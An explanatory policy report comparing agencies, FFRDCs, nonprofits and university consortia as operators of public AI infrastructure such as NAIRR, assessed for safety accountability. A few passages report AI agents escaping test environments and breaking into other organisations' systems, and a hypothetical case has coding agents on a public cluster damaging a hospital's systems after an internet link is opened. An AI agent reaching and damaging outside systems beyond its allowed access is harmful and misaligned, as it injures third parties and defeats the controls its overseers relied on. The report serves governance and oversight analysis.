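# Choosing who runs public AI infrastructure: agencies, federally funded research centers, nonprofits and university consortia compared on safety accountability

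## What is public AI infrastructure, and what does it mean to hold it accountable for safety?

Public AI infrastructure is the computing power, data, models and support services for AI work that a government pays for or owns, and that people outside the organisation running them can use. Its core is usually a cluster, a building full of specialised processors wired together so that thousands of them can share one task, such as training a language model. The infrastructure also includes datasets (some confidential), trained models, software and a help desk. Governments pay for these mainly because few universities can afford them. The NAIRR Task Force was the panel that planned the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a US programme that gives researchers access to other organisations' computers, data and models. In *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation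 Ecosystem* (2023), the Task Force warned that access to large-scale computing and data was too often limited to well-resourced organisations, and that this could skew which AI research gets done.

The operator of public AI infrastructure may be a government agency, a federally funded research and development center (a research organisation that a contractor or grantee runs for a sponsoring US agency over many years), a nonprofit, or a group of universities. The choice of operator matters for safety because its staff are often the first people who could notice that a user is doing something dangerous.

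The definition requires public money or ownership, as well as use by outsiders. It excludes a defence ministry's cluster that only the ministry's own staff may use, and a company's commercial cloud unless a government buys time on it for researchers.

Some AI infrastructure is more public than the rest. *Public AI*, a white paper by Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues (2025) for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, ranks AI projects on six levels by how open they are, what purposes they serve and who controls them. Government-funded supercomputers and data centres, including the European Union's AI Factories, are at level three. These often involve partnerships with companies, and the paper rates public control over them as moderate to high. Level six is for systems like Spain's Alia, which has public data, a public model and public computers. The ranking is a useful guide to who benefits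 and who governs, but a poor guide to safety, because a wholly public supercomputer could rank at the top even if nobody checked what its users were running.

### Six roles, and who holds them

Arguments about who is responsible for a facility quickly become confused when "the facility" refers to several organisations at once, so it helps to separate six roles.

The owner holds legal title to the building, the machines or the data. The sponsor is the government agency that funds the facility and answers for it to the legislature. The operator runs the facility day to day and employs its staff. A resource provider supplies computers, data or models to a shared programme that someone else coordinates. The user is the researcher, teacher or student who holds an allocation, meaning a grant of computing time or other access for a stated project. An outside regulator, such as a data protection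 authority, has legal powers over the facility or its users but neither funds nor runs it.

An agency that buys, houses and staffs a supercomputer is its owner, sponsor and operator. The Task Force considered managing all of NAIRR this way and acknowledged that it would make ownership, authority and responsibility clear. It decided against it because one agency would probably narrow the programme to its own mission. Under the Task Force's plan, one agency would provide core funding and oversight, a committee drawn from many agencies would set the direction, a non-governmental operator would run NAIRR day to day, and separate providers would supply most of the hardware.

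The US National Science Foundation (NSF), the agency that leads NAIRR, defined the operator's role narrowly when it invited bids for the job. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) bars the operator from spending its award on buying or running the computers that researchers use, and from running the competitions that select resources. It also requires the operator to establish security requirements for users, partners and resources. The organisation that writes the security rules therefore does not run the machines they apply to. This division could work well, but it could also cause confusion during a security breach, because the operator knows the rules while the provider controls the machines, and neither may be sure who should act.

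A university may end up both coordinating a shared programme and supplying it. In September 2026 NSF named the San Diego Supercomputer Center to lead NAIRR's operations, in collaboration with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Both centres belong to universities that have large NSF-supported computing projects of their own. The Task Force wanted the operator to evaluate the providers' service, so an operator that was also a provider would be evaluating itself. NSF removed part of this conflict by keeping the selection of resources away from the operator, but the operator would still supervise its own service day to day.

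### What accountability requires

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a study of European governance, the Dutch public administration scholar Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An arrangement that lacks any of these elements is not accountability in this sense. This definition is narrower than the everyday use of "accountable" as a compliment meaning roughly "well run", which is no use for comparing institutions.

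Several familiar safety measures are distinct from accountability. Publishing yearly figures on security incidents is transparency, which Bovens treats as a precondition for accountability. Accountability begins when somebody entitled to an answer can ask the operator why incidents doubled. Blocking all traffic from the cluster to the internet is control, which Bovens treats as a wider category because it includes ways of directing conduct in advance, whereas accountability comes after the fact. A facility needs both control and accountability. If a technician misconfigures the block, only a duty to explain will reveal whether the mistake was a one-off or a habit.

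Safety accountability is a duty to explain one's safety conduct to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. To tell whether a facility has it, one must know who must answer, to whom, with what information and what consequences can follow.

Deciding *who must answer* is hard because of what Bovens, following earlier work, calls the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to a decision in a large organisation that an outsider cannot tell whose fault the result was. Bovens describes four ways round this. A forum can hold to account the organisation itself, its head, all its members collectively, or each individual in proportion to what they did. Courts often choose the organisation because they then don't have to work out who did what. Judging individuals is fairer but needs good records. At a shared AI facility, the people involved may include a programme officer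 at the sponsor, a security engineer at the operator, a system administrator at the provider, the professor who signed the application and the student who typed the command.

Who they must answer *to* also varies. Bovens lists five kinds of forum: political (legislatures, voters, the press), legal (courts), administrative (auditors, inspectors, ombudsmen), professional (peers and disciplinary bodies) and social (interest groups and the public). These forums apply different standards. An auditor may be satisfied that the money went where it should while a court finds a breach of duty, and neither may consider whether allowing the experiment was sensible. An organisation can therefore put a lot of effort into answering to many forums without any of them competently examining its safety.

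*Information* at a computing facility mostly means allocation records, logs of what ran on the machines, and incident reports. It counts towards accountability only if the actor is made to send it to a particular forum with an explanation.

*Consequences* need only be possible. They range from fines and dismissal to public embarrassment, and the forum need not impose them itself. Many audit offices have little enforcement power but report to a parliament that can put pressure on a minister. Bovens calls this diagonal accountability, as opposed to vertical accountability, where the forum holds formal power over the actor.

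The Ethics Advisory Board that the Task Force proposed for NAIRR shows how small the difference can be between advising an operator and holding it accountable. Its members would evaluate whether users' work was ethical, handle complaints and write annual guidance. But the operator would choose the members, with input from the government side, and the board would report to the operator's executives, so on those facts it is an adviser. The Task Force also wanted the operator to pass the board's reports to the federal office that supervises the operator and has power over it. This brings the arrangement close to diagonal accountability, provided that the reports are candid and somebody in the federal office reads them.

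Bovens was writing about public bodies, but his definition also covers the many private corporations and universities that operate AI infrastructure, since the actor may be any organisation with a duty to explain itself. A more serious limit is that the definition determines only whether an actor is accountable, not whether it is accountable enough. For that separate judgement, Bovens gives three standards: whether elected bodies can monitor and correct the actor, whether the arrangement curbs abuses of power, and whether the organisation learns from it.

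These standards can conflict, and in safety work they do so over incident reports. A research team has a strong reason to keep quiet about an accident if it expects to lose its computing time for reporting it, but little reason to be careful if it can never lose that time. More accountability is therefore not automatically better. *Does Public Accountability Work?* (Bovens, Schillemans and 't Hart, 2008) noted that critics complain of "overloads" as well as "deficits".

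### What can go wrong

Four kinds of harm matter most here.

An approved user may do dangerous research. The operator grants access to a person and a project, and either may turn out to differ from the application. The user might train a model to find security holes in other people's software, or fine-tune one until it helps with a biological weapon. The Task Force proposed that scrutiny should rise with the size of the request. Staff would approve small allocations, worth about $1,000, in under two weeks based on a simple form, while panels of experts would review large ones. This is a sensible way to ration computing time, but it has an obvious gap as a safety filter, because a small project that adapts an existing model can be more dangerous than a huge one that simulates the weather.

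Somebody may steal models or data. The Task Force called AI research a "high-value target" for attackers and pointed out that they get in through human mistakes as well as technical flaws. Each additional supplier gives them another way in. In 2026 SOFX, a news site, reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was investigating a claim that outsiders had reached its restricted model Claude Mythos Preview through a vendor's systems. One claim under investigation is little evidence of how often this happens, but a public programme with dozens of suppliers has the same kind of exposure.

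AI agents, models that take actions on a computer with little supervision, may reach systems outside the facility. In July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that their agents had got out of test environments and broken into other organisations' systems, as Chan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. The person who gives an agent a task may intend no harm and may not know that anything has happened.

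The last kind of harm comes from negligence by the operator, such as a missed software update, an unread log, or a safeguard that somebody assumed was in place. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) shows how such lapses can happen between competent organisations. Anthropic and its outside testing partner misunderstood each other about internet access, so machines that both believed were isolated could reach the internet. Anthropic concluded that checking the connections beforehand and watching the logs in real time could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed the intrusions. It is unclear whether a court would call this negligent. Such misunderstandings are probably more likely at a shared public facility, which may have a coordinator, several providers and hundreds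 of user teams.

### A test case

The following case is hypothetical. It leaves open who operates the cluster, so that one can change the operator and see what else changes.

A university research team has computing time on a public cluster to run autonomous coding agents, which write software, run it and choose their own next step. In return, the team has accepted three safety conditions. The agents must have no access to networks outside the cluster, and the team must log everything the agents do and report any incident to the operator within a day.

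A team member opens an internet connection so that the agents can download software. For several days nobody keeps the logs, and in that time the agents get into a hospital's computer systems and damage them. The hospital must postpone operations and pay for repairs. Nobody on the team intended this. The team finds out and says nothing, and four days later the hospital traces the traffic to the cluster and telephones the operator.

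How was a user able to open that connection, and who was responsible for preventing or noticing it? Who pays the hospital: the team members, their university, the operator, the owner of the machines, or the taxpayer? Who can punish the team, and can they do more than close its account? If the operator's staff overlooked warning signs, who can hold the operator accountable?

### The four criteria

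*Independence* is the operator's freedom to make safety decisions on their merits, despite pressure from politicians, suppliers and its own users. In the test case, it matters when the operator has to decide whether to suspend a well-connected professor. Too much independence is also a problem, because an operator that nobody can overrule is not accountable to anyone.

*Security* requires the operator to keep thieves away from computers, data and models, and to keep whatever runs inside from getting out. Conventional computer security has focused mostly on intruders, but the damage to the hospital came from something that got out.

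*Liability* concerns who pays when someone is harmed, and whether the injured person can collect. Sovereign immunity means nobody can sue a government without its consent. An indemnity is a promise by one party, here usually the government, to cover another's legal liability. Either can change how much an operator stands to lose from its own carelessness, and an indemnity may also persuade a capable organisation to take on the job.

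*Power over users* is the operator's ability to set safety conditions, check that users meet them, and respond when they do not. Legal authority is only part of this. An operator may have the right to exclude a team but lack the logs to show what the team did, or its only penalty may be so severe that it never uses it.

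## What are the four institutional forms?

Whoever sets up a public AI facility has to decide six things: what creates the operator, who owns the equipment, who employs the staff, which legal instrument binds the operator to the government, how long that arrangement lasts, and how the government can remove an operator that performs badly. The four usual labels (agency, FFRDC, nonprofit, university consortium) each refer to a common set of answers. The legal definitions are American and much less clear-cut than the labels suggest.

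### Agency-run facilities

In the simplest form, a government agency runs the infrastructure itself. Congress assigns the agency its task by statute and funds it through appropriations, usually one year at a time. The agency's civil servants buy the machines, run them and decide who may use them. Because the sponsor and the operator are the same body, there is no contract between them, and orders pass down an ordinary chain of command. Companies may supply hardware or technicians, but a federal official stays in charge.

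According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2021), federal agencies committed $42.4 billion to research and development in their own facilities in fiscal year 2020, compared with $15.4 billion for work at FFRDCs.

Under the agency form, a government agency runs the infrastructure itself, so there is no separate operator to dismiss. The agency's head can replace a facility's director, within civil service rules, and Congress can withhold funding or move the programme to another agency. Putting the job out to tender would mean abandoning the agency form.

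The usual complaint about agencies is that they cannot hire. They must follow federal limits on pay and recruitment, many of which do not apply to contractors. The Congressional Research Service traces the FFRDC back to the Second World War, when people widely believed that government was too inflexible to recruit and keep scientists. This is not a measurement of how well agencies hired, but the belief is plausible for AI, where companies compete for the same engineers. The Congressional Research Service's *The Quasi Government*, a study of bodies that are part public and part private, lists less flattering motives for creating them, including a wish to avoid another federal "bureaucracy", a wish to escape ceilings on staff numbers and pay, and a belief in management flexibility "even at the cost of less accountability to representative institutions".

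### Contract or cooperative agreement?

In every other form, an outside organisation runs the facility under an agreement with the sponsor, in practice either a procurement contract or a cooperative agreement. A plain grant is also possible, but grants are meant for work in which the agency expects no substantial involvement, so they are a poor fit for a facility that the sponsor intends to supervise.

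The U.S. Code requires an agency to use a contract when it is mainly buying property or services for the government's direct benefit or use. The agency must use a cooperative agreement when it is mainly supporting someone else's work for a public purpose and expects to be substantially involved in that work.

A cluster that simulates nuclear weapons for the Department of Energy clearly calls for a contract. A cluster used by graduate students across the country looks more like support for research, which points to a cooperative agreement. The statute still lets an agency use a contract whenever it decides that one is appropriate in a specific instance, but an agency buying a service for itself may not treat the purchase as assistance.

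An agency might want a contract even for a facility that mostly serves outsiders, because a contractor owes it a defined service that it can inspect, reject and refuse to pay for. The recipient of a cooperative agreement carries out a publicly supported project, often one it designed, with "substantial involvement" from the agency. The statute doesn't define that term, so the agency's powers depend heavily on what the two sides write down. If the agency wants to be able to order the suspension of a research team, it needs to put that power in the agreement before anything goes wrong.

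Under both instruments, an agency may let a university or nonprofit research organisation own equipment bought with a scientific research award, on whatever conditions the agency considers appropriate. The agency could use those conditions to keep some say over equipment it does not own.

The rules for ending the two instruments early also differ. Federal contracts normally let the government terminate for its own convenience, but it must then settle the contractor's costs. A cooperative agreement's own terms and government-wide rules for financial assistance determine how it can end early. The government-wide rules may soon change, because the Office of Management and Budget proposed sweeping revisions in May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Second Quarter 2026 Government Contracts Policy and Regulatory Review* (2026).

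### Federally funded research and development centers

"FFRDC" is the name of a relationship with government that several kinds of organisation can have. The rules for it are in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs federal purchasing. Older documents cite them as section 35.017, but they are now subpart 35.4 of the *FAR Overhaul*, a rewrite of the whole regulation that the interagency FAR Council began in 2025. Crowell & Moring's *FAR Part 35 Crosswalk* matches the old numbers to the new ones. Nearly all agencies have adopted the interim texts, but the rewrite is not yet permanent. The Council published a formal proposal covering these rules on 18 September 2026 and took comments until 19 October, but gave no date for a final version, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026).

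A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) exists to meet a special long-term research or development need that neither the government nor its existing contractors can meet as effectively. A university, a consortium of universities, a nonprofit or an industrial firm may run one if the center is autonomous or a clearly separate unit of its parent.

Creating one takes some effort. The sponsor must

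- verify that no existing source could do the job effectively;
- publish its intention at least 90 days before the contract action and ask for comments, unless a law requires the center;
- make sure the government has enough expertise of its own to judge the center's work;
- notify the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy;
- obtain the approval of the agency's head.

An agency that wants a new AI center will probably find the existing-source test the hardest to pass. The national laboratories already run very large computers, and commercial clouds sell computing to anyone, so the agency would have to explain what it needs that neither can offer. Before spending defence money to run a center that did not exist before June 1986, the agency must also report to Congress and wait 60 days.

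The sponsor and the center then sign a sponsoring agreement. It sets out the center's purpose, how to end the relationship, who owns the capital assets afterward, what happens to any reserves, and whether the center may work for anyone else. The agreement can last up to five years, and the sponsor may renew it for up to five years at a time.

A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) has more access than an ordinary contractor to government and suppliers' data, including sensitive and proprietary data, and to government staff, facilities and equipment. In return, it must act in the public interest with objectivity and independence, stay free of organisational conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. It may not use its privileged access to compete with private firms, and it may not bid against other organisations for federal contracts, except contracts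 to operate an FFRDC. Its parent organisation and sister companies may still bid as usual.

This is a promising start for safety accountability. In Bovens's terms, the sponsor is a forum with a right to information and a duty to be competent enough to judge it, and the five-yearly review supplies a possible consequence. Before each renewal, the sponsor must examine whether it still needs the center, whether anyone else could do the work, how efficiently and effectively the center meets its needs, whether management keeps costs down, and whether the center still meets the conditions for setting one up. Safety and security are not on the list. A sensible sponsor would add them to the agreement, but a sponsor could comply fully with the FFRDC rule and still renew an operator with a terrible record on both.

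The Congressional Research Service counted 42 federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) in July 2021, sponsored or co-sponsored by 12 agencies. The Department of Energy had 16, the Department of Defense 10 and the National Science Foundation six. Twenty-seven were laboratories, and the other 15 mainly gave advice or engineering support. The Service describes FFRDCs as government-owned, which was one of the criteria when the government adopted the name in 1967. The current rule doesn't require government ownership and leaves the matter to the sponsoring agreement.

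At the national laboratories, most of which are FFRDCs, the Department of Energy usually owns the site and hires an operator under a management and operating contract. FAR Subpart 17.6 defines such a contract as an agreement to operate, maintain or support a government-owned or government-controlled research, development, production or testing establishment devoted wholly or mainly to the contracting agency's major programmes. The operator employs the scientists, guards and system administrators. When a new company takes over the contract, most of them normally stay and become its employees.

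The government can therefore remove an operator and keep the center. The Department of Energy held a competition to run Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, and in 2018 awarded the contract to Triad National Security. The department's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* (2026) lists Triad's members as Battelle (a nonprofit research organisation), the University of California and Texas A&M University. The University of California had also belonged to the outgoing company, so a new operator can include a member of the old one. If the sponsor no longer needs the center, it must phase the center out unless another agency takes over the sponsorship.

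Operators last much longer than five years. The DOE Office of Science's *Management and Operating (M&O) Contracts* records that Iowa State University won the contract for Ames Laboratory in an open competition in 2007. The contract had a base term of five years and 15 possible "award terms", extra years that a contractor earns by performing well. Iowa State earned all 15 and then received another five years without competition, which takes it to the end of 2031. The University of Chicago's company won the contract for Argonne National Laboratory in 2006, and Bennet (2026), in *Energy Department Signs Contract to Extend Management of Argonne National Laboratory*, reported that it would stay on under a new contract. In 2021 Pacific Northwest National Laboratory was still operating under a contract from 1964. Contractors can be replaced, but the prospect is remote, so the Department relies on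 fees and fines to discipline them.

The Defense Department also uses university-affiliated research centers, which are similar to FFRDCs. A university hosts each center, education is part of its mission, and it has more freedom than an FFRDC to compete for work.

### Nonprofit operators

A nonprofit operator is a private corporation with its own board, and its staff are private employees. A sponsor can hire an existing nonprofit or arrange for a new one, and the law treats the two options very differently.

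Hiring a nonprofit is straightforward. The sponsor can check its history and sign a contract or cooperative agreement with it for a fixed period. If the sponsor is dissatisfied, it can end the award or choose another organization next time. The nonprofit loses that income but survives, since it usually has other work.

A sponsor could give a new body a single mission and design its board and safety duties from scratch. However, the Government Corporation Control Act bars an agency from setting up or taking over a corporation to do government work on its behalf unless a federal law specifically allows it. Congress passed the Act in 1945 after finding that agencies had been setting up corporations under state law, which put large sums of federal money beyond Congress's view.

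In the 1990s, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) wanted private bodies to administer two subsidy programmes, one for internet connections in schools and libraries and one for rural health care, and it told a telephone industry association to create them. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, concluded in *Comments on the Federal Communications Commission's Implementation of Section 254(h)* (1998) that the FCC had violated the Act, because the two corporations acted as its agents and Congress had authorised neither. As private bodies, they were also outside the federal statutes on procurement, ethics, lobbying and public disclosure, and Congress had no direct oversight of them. Nextgov's *FCC backpedals on E-Rate management* (1998) reported that by May the FCC was proposing to move the work to an organisation that already handled billing for such programmes, though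 its officials did not admit fault.

Other agencies normally treat the legal opinions of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel as binding. The Office's *Whether the Creation of Natcast Violates the Government Corporation Control Act* (2025) contains the current executive-branch reading, which uses a three-step test.

1. Has Congress specifically authorised the corporation? A general power to make agreements is not enough, and neither is an instruction to work with the private sector.
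2. Did the agency establish or acquire it? An agency can establish a corporation without ever owning or controlling it. The Office looks at the founders' links to the agency, at whether the agency's support went beyond informal encouragement, and at whether the agency had a hand in the charter and bylaws. Using private people as go-betweens does not help.
3. Does the corporation act as an agency? This depends on who created it, what it is for, where its money comes from and how far the government controls it.

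The Office applied this test and found that the Commerce Department had acted unlawfully in creating Natcast, a nonprofit meant to run a national semiconductor center. The department has declared its funding agreement with Natcast void. The Office had earlier told the department, informally and with heavy caveats, that the arrangement was lawful. A sponsor would be unwise to build a long-lived institution on such tentative advice. The finding about go-betweens is better supported, because GAO, which answers to Congress, had reached it independently in 1998.

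A nonprofit created by an agency can get into legal trouble if the agency controls it too closely or too loosely. The Office thinks weak control can make the legal problem worse, because Congress was worried about corporations spending federal money unmonitored. It also pointed out, without settling the matter, that a department may be delegating public power unconstitutionally if it hands its own functions to a body it has little control over.

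That leaves two ways to create a purpose-built nonprofit. Congress can authorise one, as it did for the foundations that support the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy, or private people can found one on their own initiative and the agency can then do business with it. In 2000 the Office approved a deal between NASA and a company that private investors had created without NASA's encouragement, with their own bylaws and their own commercial interest in the project. It would be much harder to show that a nonprofit was founded independently if its only purpose was to run a government cluster on government money.

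A purpose-built body is also hard to discipline once it exists. If the sponsor is its only customer, ending the award would probably close it and leave the sponsor with machines and nobody to run them. The sponsor will therefore be tempted to forgive many failings.

### University consortia

Universities that want to run a facility together can form a corporation or choose a leader.

In a joint corporation, the universities found a company, usually a nonprofit, and help choose its board. The corporation signs the agreement with the government and employs the staff, and the sponsor deals with one chief executive. Legally, this is a nonprofit operator whose members are universities, so the Government Corporation Control Act matters here too. Universities that set up the corporation themselves should have no difficulty with the Act, but an agency that picks the founders and drafts the bylaws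 invites the same objection that GAO made to the FCC.

In a consortium with a lead university, one university signs with the sponsor and passes some of the money and work to the others through subawards, which are agreements between the lead and each partner. The partners form no new organisation, and each employs its own people and follows its own policies. The team that San Diego leads for NAIRR looks closer to this model.

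This difference matters in an emergency. Suppose the coding agents in the hospital case were running on a partner's machines. The head of a joint corporation can order an employee to cut the connection, but a lead university's project director has to ask an administrator at another university, who reports to someone else and may define an emergency differently. The lead answers to the sponsor for the whole project, but its authority over a partner depends on the terms of the subaward. A carefully drafted subaward can fix this by giving the lead the right to order an immediate shutdown.

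Removing a consortium can be difficult for a different reason. If the sponsor has let the universities keep title to the equipment, it can still withhold future money, but it cannot transfer the equipment to a new operator the way the Department of Energy does at its laboratories.

### One facility, several forms

The National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, whose future is now in dispute, fits three of the four labels, which shows how poorly they work as categories. NSF has long sponsored it as an FFRDC, and its operator has been the University Corporation for Atmospheric Research, a nonprofit that is also a consortium of universities. Legal agreements also vary among FFRDCs. NSF has used a cooperative agreement with the center's operator, whereas the Department of Energy uses contracts with the operators of its FFRDCs.

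Los Alamos is also an FFRDC, but its operator is a company formed by two universities and a nonprofit. Ames is an FFRDC run by a single university. Only the agency-run form doesn't overlap with the others, because a civil servant cannot also be a contractor's employee.

Each "form" combines several choices that a government can make separately: what kind of organisation runs the facility, whether it has FFRDC status, who owns the machines, whether the instrument is a contract or a cooperative agreement, and how often the sponsor reopens the competition. A safety argument that universities are hard to control may really be an objection to cooperative agreements, or to universities owning the hardware, and a sponsor could change either without changing the operator. Likewise, the Department of Energy can replace a contractor without losing the laboratory mostly because it owns the site.

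The table gives the usual answers for each form. The FFRDC column can be combined with either of the two columns to its right.

| | Agency | FFRDC | Nonprofit | University consortium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What creates it | Statute and appropriations | Sponsor's decision, with the agency head's approval, and a sponsoring agreement | Private founders, or Congress; an agency may not create one to act for it without specific authority | Universities, through a joint corporation or a lead university with subawards |
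| Who owns the equipment | Government | Usually government at the national laboratories; elsewhere depends on the agreement | Government or the nonprofit, depending on the award | Government, the corporation or individual universities, depending on the award |
| Who employs the staff | Government, as civil servants | The contractor or other operator | The nonprofit | The joint corporation, or each university separately |
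| What binds it to government | Statute and chain of command | Sponsoring agreement, with a management and operating contract or a cooperative agreement | Contract or cooperative agreement | Contract or cooperative agreement, plus subawards if there is a lead university |
| How long it lasts | As long as Congress funds it | Up to five years at a time, often renewed for decades | The term of the award | The term of the award |
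| How to remove the operator | Replace the director, or have Congress move or end the programme | Hold a new competition and keep the center, or end the sponsorship | End the award or choose another operator | End the award or choose another operator, possibly losing the equipment |

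## Which forms have governments chosen for AI computing so far?

The longest public debate over who should run AI computing has been about the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). Advisers first recommended a federally funded research and development center, then an independent operator outside government. In 2026 the National Science Foundation gave the work to two university supercomputer centers. People mostly argued about access to data, speed, hiring and cost. Safety came up but was seldom the deciding factor, in the United States or elsewhere.

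### Stanford's advice: an FFRDC first

Congress ordered a plan for NAIRR in January 2021. That October, *Building a National AI Research Resource* (Ho, King et al., 2021) compared three bodies that might run it: an FFRDC, a partnership between government and companies, and a new federal agency. The paper was written for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which had proposed the resource together with 21 other universities. Stanford had lobbied for the law, and the institute takes money and cloud credits from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The paper disclosed all this and said that donors had no part in the work, but Stanford also expected to use the resource.

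The main criterion for judging each body was how easily it could get government data and combine it with computing power. Federal agencies hold records that researchers badly want, but the Privacy Act of 1974 restricts linking records between agencies, and many agencies are reluctant to share even when the law allows it.

The FFRDC did best on that test. It has privileged access to government data and can hire more easily than an agency, and NSF had already sponsored such centers. But an FFRDC works for its sponsor, so NSF's center would have no special claim on the health department's records. Ho and colleagues suggested either having several agencies co-sponsor one center or creating several FFRDCs, one per agency, modeled on the national laboratories. Separate centers would each need their own computing, which they could buy from commercial cloud providers at first.

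For the longer term they preferred a partnership governed jointly by federal officials, academics and technology companies. They worried that FFRDCs overspend and let their equipment age. NASA's inspector general had found that more than half the equipment at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, an FFRDC, was at least 50 years old. A partnership might also bring in private data. Their most relevant precedent was a consortium of 43 public and private members that gave free computing time to COVID-19 researchers. They acknowledged that the evidence on partnerships is contested and that results depend heavily on how the parties divide the work.

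A new agency came last. Congress could give it a permanent staff and the power to make other agencies share data, and could even make it legally liable for leaks. But it would start with no data of its own, hire slowly and have no experience building supercomputers, and a new president could more easily interfere with it.

The argument that an FFRDC would be quick to start looks optimistic. The existing-source test alone would have been awkward for NSF, which was already paying for supercomputers at several universities. The partnership option has a different problem, because "public-private partnership" describes who contributes and who shares control, but not which organisation signs the agreement and employs the staff. If the companies that supply the computers also sit on the governing board, they help to judge their own service. Ho and colleagues discussed privacy, ethics and security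 elsewhere in their paper, but these had little influence on the ranking of the three forms.

### The Task Force's plan: an independent operator with many overseers

The NAIRR Task Force had 12 members, drawn equally from government, universities and private organisations. Its January 2023 plan rejected management by a single agency and drew on how the US runs synchrotrons and neutron sources, large machines that scientists from many fields share. One agency, the steward, is responsible for the core of each facility, and others pay for the experimental stations around it.

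A majority of the NAIRR Task Force wanted NSF to be NAIRR's steward because of its ties to researchers and its record of funding shared computing. The members wanted the operator to be outside government so that it could keep a stable expert staff, make its own agreements with suppliers and work "with a high degree of objectivity". They did not specify what kind of organisation it should be, and it could be a new legal entity or a consortium of universities, companies, laboratories and FFRDCs.

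Under the plan, a Steering Committee of deputy and assistant secretaries from the main agencies would help choose the operator, approve its budget and operating plan, and decide which suppliers to admit. The committee would have "ultimate accountability" for NAIRR's success. A programme office of 8 to 10 federal employees, including ethics experts, would supervise the operator day to day and hire an outside evaluator. The operator would publish an annual report.

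The Task Force wanted $2.6 billion over six years, or more than $400 million a year, most of it for computers and data. The programme office would have had one official for every $43 million to $54 million of annual spending. That ratio is less alarming because other agencies would have had their own staff watching the suppliers they funded, but the office would still have had little time to read logs or visit sites. The Steering Committee had plenty of formal power, but its deputy secretaries would have had even less time, and it seems unlikely that they would have asked why a particular cluster had lost its logs for three days.

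The Task Force wanted the operator to do much more for ethics review than appoint an advisory board. The operator would write criteria for judging research proposals on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, send them to the Steering Committee for review, and publish them. Every user would take a course on rights and responsibilities before getting access and every year afterward. Researchers would have a confidential way to report concerns, and the public could look up each project's team, methods and data in a register. These measures were mainly meant to prevent biased models and misuse of personal data. The criteria would have been poorly suited to a case like an AI agent hacking a hospital, although the board's remit did include AI risks in general.

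### The pilot: partnership came first

Following an executive order from President Biden, NSF launched a pilot in January 2024, before Congress had funded the plan. It did so with 10 other federal agencies and 25 partners from outside government, according to NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot*. Companies including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft contributed. So the United States began with the partnership that Stanford had recommended for later, and it never set up the FFRDC.

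In practice, the pilot was close to the agency-run form. NSF led it through what it called "light-weight governance structures" and paid separate teams to run the website, handle applications and help users. According to NSF's description at the launch, the National Institutes of Health and the Energy Department led the part for sensitive data. The pilot grew from about 400 research teams and educators in its first 18 months to roughly 900 after two and a half years.

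Ethics review was no longer among the criteria in an early call from the NAIRR Pilot. The six criteria were fit with the call's theme, readiness, technical feasibility, need for the computers, the team's experience, and the estimate of resources. The pilot's opening theme was safe, secure and trustworthy AI, so a reviewer could reward a project for studying safety, but none of the criteria covered whether the project itself was safe.

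### The award: two university centers

Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* reported that the pilot had been due to end in January 2026. In September 2025, NSF invited bids for a "lean and sustainable" permanent operations center. NSF cited the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which had recommended such a center.

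Universities, nonprofits and companies could bid, as could federal agencies and FFRDCs within limits. NSF was stricter about the number of organisations than about their type. It refused joint proposals from several institutions, let bidders draw leaders from only one institution besides their own, and required the director to spend more than half their time on the job. NSF said it expected strong central leadership. These rules help solve the problem of many hands, at least inside the operator.

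The center's job was also smaller than the one in the Task Force's plan. It would leave the computers and the choice of suppliers to others, and at first the pilot's teams would keep handling applications for computing time. The center had a year to propose how it might take over that work or collaborate with the teams. Its early duties were mostly to gather users' views, integrate data and other resources, set security requirements, and build a website where researchers could find and request resources.

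On 1 September 2026, NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center a five-year, $35 million cooperative agreement, with the Texas Advanced Computing Center as its partner. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) lists five leaders, four from San Diego and one from Texas. NSF said it chose the centers for their decades of experience with national facilities and the millions of users they had supported.

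NSF chose an operator for AI infrastructure by describing the job and holding a competition. It never announced that universities were the right form for the role, and the result has more to do with who already had the skills than with any theory of accountability.

### What accountability gained and lost

The table compares the Task Force's plan with the terms on which NSF invited bids and made the award.

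| | Task Force plan, 2023 | NSF's terms, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's budget | $55–65 million a year | $35 million over five years, for a smaller job |
| Strategic direction | Steering Committee approves the operator's plan and budget | NSF decides, with input from other agencies |
| Federal oversight staff | 8 to 10 people, some on loan from other agencies | Programme office inside NSF, of no stated size |
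| Choice of resources | Operator vets them and makes recommendations | Operator does not run the competitions |
| Outside evaluator | Required, at about $5 million a year | Optional |
| Review of the operator | Periodic, with no fixed date | At 24 months, with later funding at stake |
| Users' representatives | Operator picks a committee | Users elect the chair and board of a forum |
| Ethics board | Required | None |
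| Reports by the operator | Public every year | To NSF every year, with a public summary at the end |

NSF must review the operator's record at 24 months, and it has said that the outcome will affect the level of support for the remaining years. The prospect of reduced support gives NSF more practical leverage than the distant possibility of the operator losing the whole job. Users can also criticise the operator through a forum that it does not control. They will probably complain about waiting times more often than about lax security, so the forum is more useful for catching poor service than poor safety.

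The operator also answers to a simpler chain of command. If something goes wrong, Congress can ask NSF to explain, and NSF cannot blame a committee of a dozen agencies. But fewer people outside NSF have standing to object. The other agencies still sit on a Steering Committee, though NSF describes their role as providing input.

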